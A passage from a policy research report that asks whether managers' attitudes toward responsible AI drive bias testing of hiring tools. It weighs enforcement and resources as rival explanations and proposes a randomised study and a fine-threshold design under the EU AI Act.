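| Survey of product managers | Leaders' stated commitment, practice | Respondents' own reports |
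| Start-up's workshop and follow-up | Attitude, practice, product | Eight weeks of work, reported by the company's governance officer |
| Wang and colleagues on White House promises | Stated policy, practice | Companies' publications |
| Blankvoort and colleagues | Practice (publishing a required document) | Researchers' search |
| Pulp mills | Attitude, harm | Pollution data |
| Safety climate | Attitude, practice, harm | Injury data and workers' reports |

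When a study finds better attitudes and better conduct together, something else, such as enforcement, may cause both. Suppose 200 companies make hiring tools and an authority regularly inspects half of them. The inspections persuade most managers that bias tests matter and also make companies run the tests, but the attitudes themselves have no effect on testing.

| | Managers think testing matters | Managers think it doesn't |
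| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspected companies | 48 of 80 test (60%) | 12 of 20 test (60%) |
| Other companies | 2 of 20 test (10%) | 8 of 80 test (10%) |
| All companies | 50 of 100 test (50%) | 20 of 100 test (20%) |

Researchers who didn't ask about inspections would find that companies with favourable attitudes were two and a half times as likely to test. They might recommend workshops to improve attitudes, which in this example wouldn't increase testing.

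Some evidence supports the enforcement explanation. In the managers' experiment, a paragraph about the law was enough to raise concern. Deng and colleagues found that European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI than others and often mentioned EU rules, particularly on data protection. Privacy came first in all four studies that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, and it is also the area where the law is oldest and best known.

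But an organisation can know about a law without expecting an inspection. The major AI developers knew about the duty to publish training summaries but published none while it went unenforced, and New York employers did little about a hiring law that the city barely policed. These cases suggest that enforcement matters for conduct, but nobody measured attitudes in either case, so they provide no evidence about attitudes.

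A company's resources could also produce both good attitudes and good conduct. A company with a legal department can afford to send its managers on courses and run bias tests. The six highest scorers in the White House audit were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Apple, one of the world's richest companies, came last, so money alone is not enough. The six may also have scored well because governments and journalists watch them most closely, or because most of the commitments were written with companies like them in mind.

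Compliance also depends on how a company uses its resources. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organisations in these fields often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or staff with the right expertise. Their managers may have been sincere about fairness, but testing remained improvised without people able to do it.

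Behaviour may also change attitudes, just as injuries change the safety climate. A team that has found a serious fault by running a bias test is more likely to think such tests are useful. If this effect is strong, a company would do better to require the test than to try to change attitudes first.

### A study that could tell the explanations apart

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change attitudes, enforcement and resources independently, and then look at the product. They could do this with 160 makers of hiring tools, by drawing lots three times for each company:

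- **Attitude.** Half the companies get a workshop for managers and developers about what biased rankings do to applicants.
- **Enforcement.** Half get a letter from the national authority announcing an inspection within a year, and the authority carries it out.
- **Resources.** Half get money to pay an engineer to work on bias testing for three months.

Some companies would get all three measures, some none, and the rest one or two. Because the draws are independent, each measure can be tested by comparing the roughly 80 companies that get it with the roughly 80 that don't. If 20% of companies would repair a biased ranking anyway and one of the measures raised this to 40%, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

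The researchers would send questionnaires before the study and a year later, and would read the release plans and test logs. To check the product, they would submit pairs of applications that differ in only one detail, such as a career break, and compare the scores. The testers shouldn't know what each company had received. Harm is the hardest to measure, because the researchers would also need employers' shortlists.

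| Result after a year | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The workshop improves both attitudes and rankings | Changing attitudes helps applicants |
| The workshop improves attitudes, but the rankings stay the same | Attitudes change without affecting the product |
| The letter improves attitudes and rankings, and the workshop doesn't improve rankings | Enforcement drives both and explains the link in surveys |
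| Only the money improves rankings | Companies lacked the means |
| The workshop improves rankings only at companies that also got the letter or the money | Attitudes matter once a company has a reason or the means to act |

The last result would be the hardest to establish because it requires comparing smaller groups, and 160 companies might be too few. It may also be the most likely, given the evidence from the pulp mills and the Australian businesses.

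The main obstacle is that an authority would have to agree to choose some of its inspections at random. Authorities also can't enforce the high-risk duties before December 2027, so the study couldn't start until 2028. Companies that volunteer for a study of compliance are likely to be the keenest to comply. Researchers could avoid this bias by sampling companies from the EU database of high-risk systems and comparing all of them by the group they were randomly assigned to, including those that refused the workshop.

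A cheaper study could use the jump in the AI Act's maximum fines at 750 employees. If two makers of hiring tools each have a turnover of €100 million, but one has 740 employees and the other 760, their resources are almost the same. Yet the first, as a small mid-cap, faces a fine of up to €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties, while the second faces up to €15 million.

If companies just above the 750-employee limit tested for bias more often than those just below it, the higher penalty ceiling would be the most likely reason. If their managers also cared more about bias, that would be evidence that penalties affect attitudes too. However, few makers of hiring tools have close to 750 employees, so researchers would need to include other high-risk products. Some managers may not know which ceiling applies to them, and a company that wants the lower ceiling could stop hiring at 749 employees.
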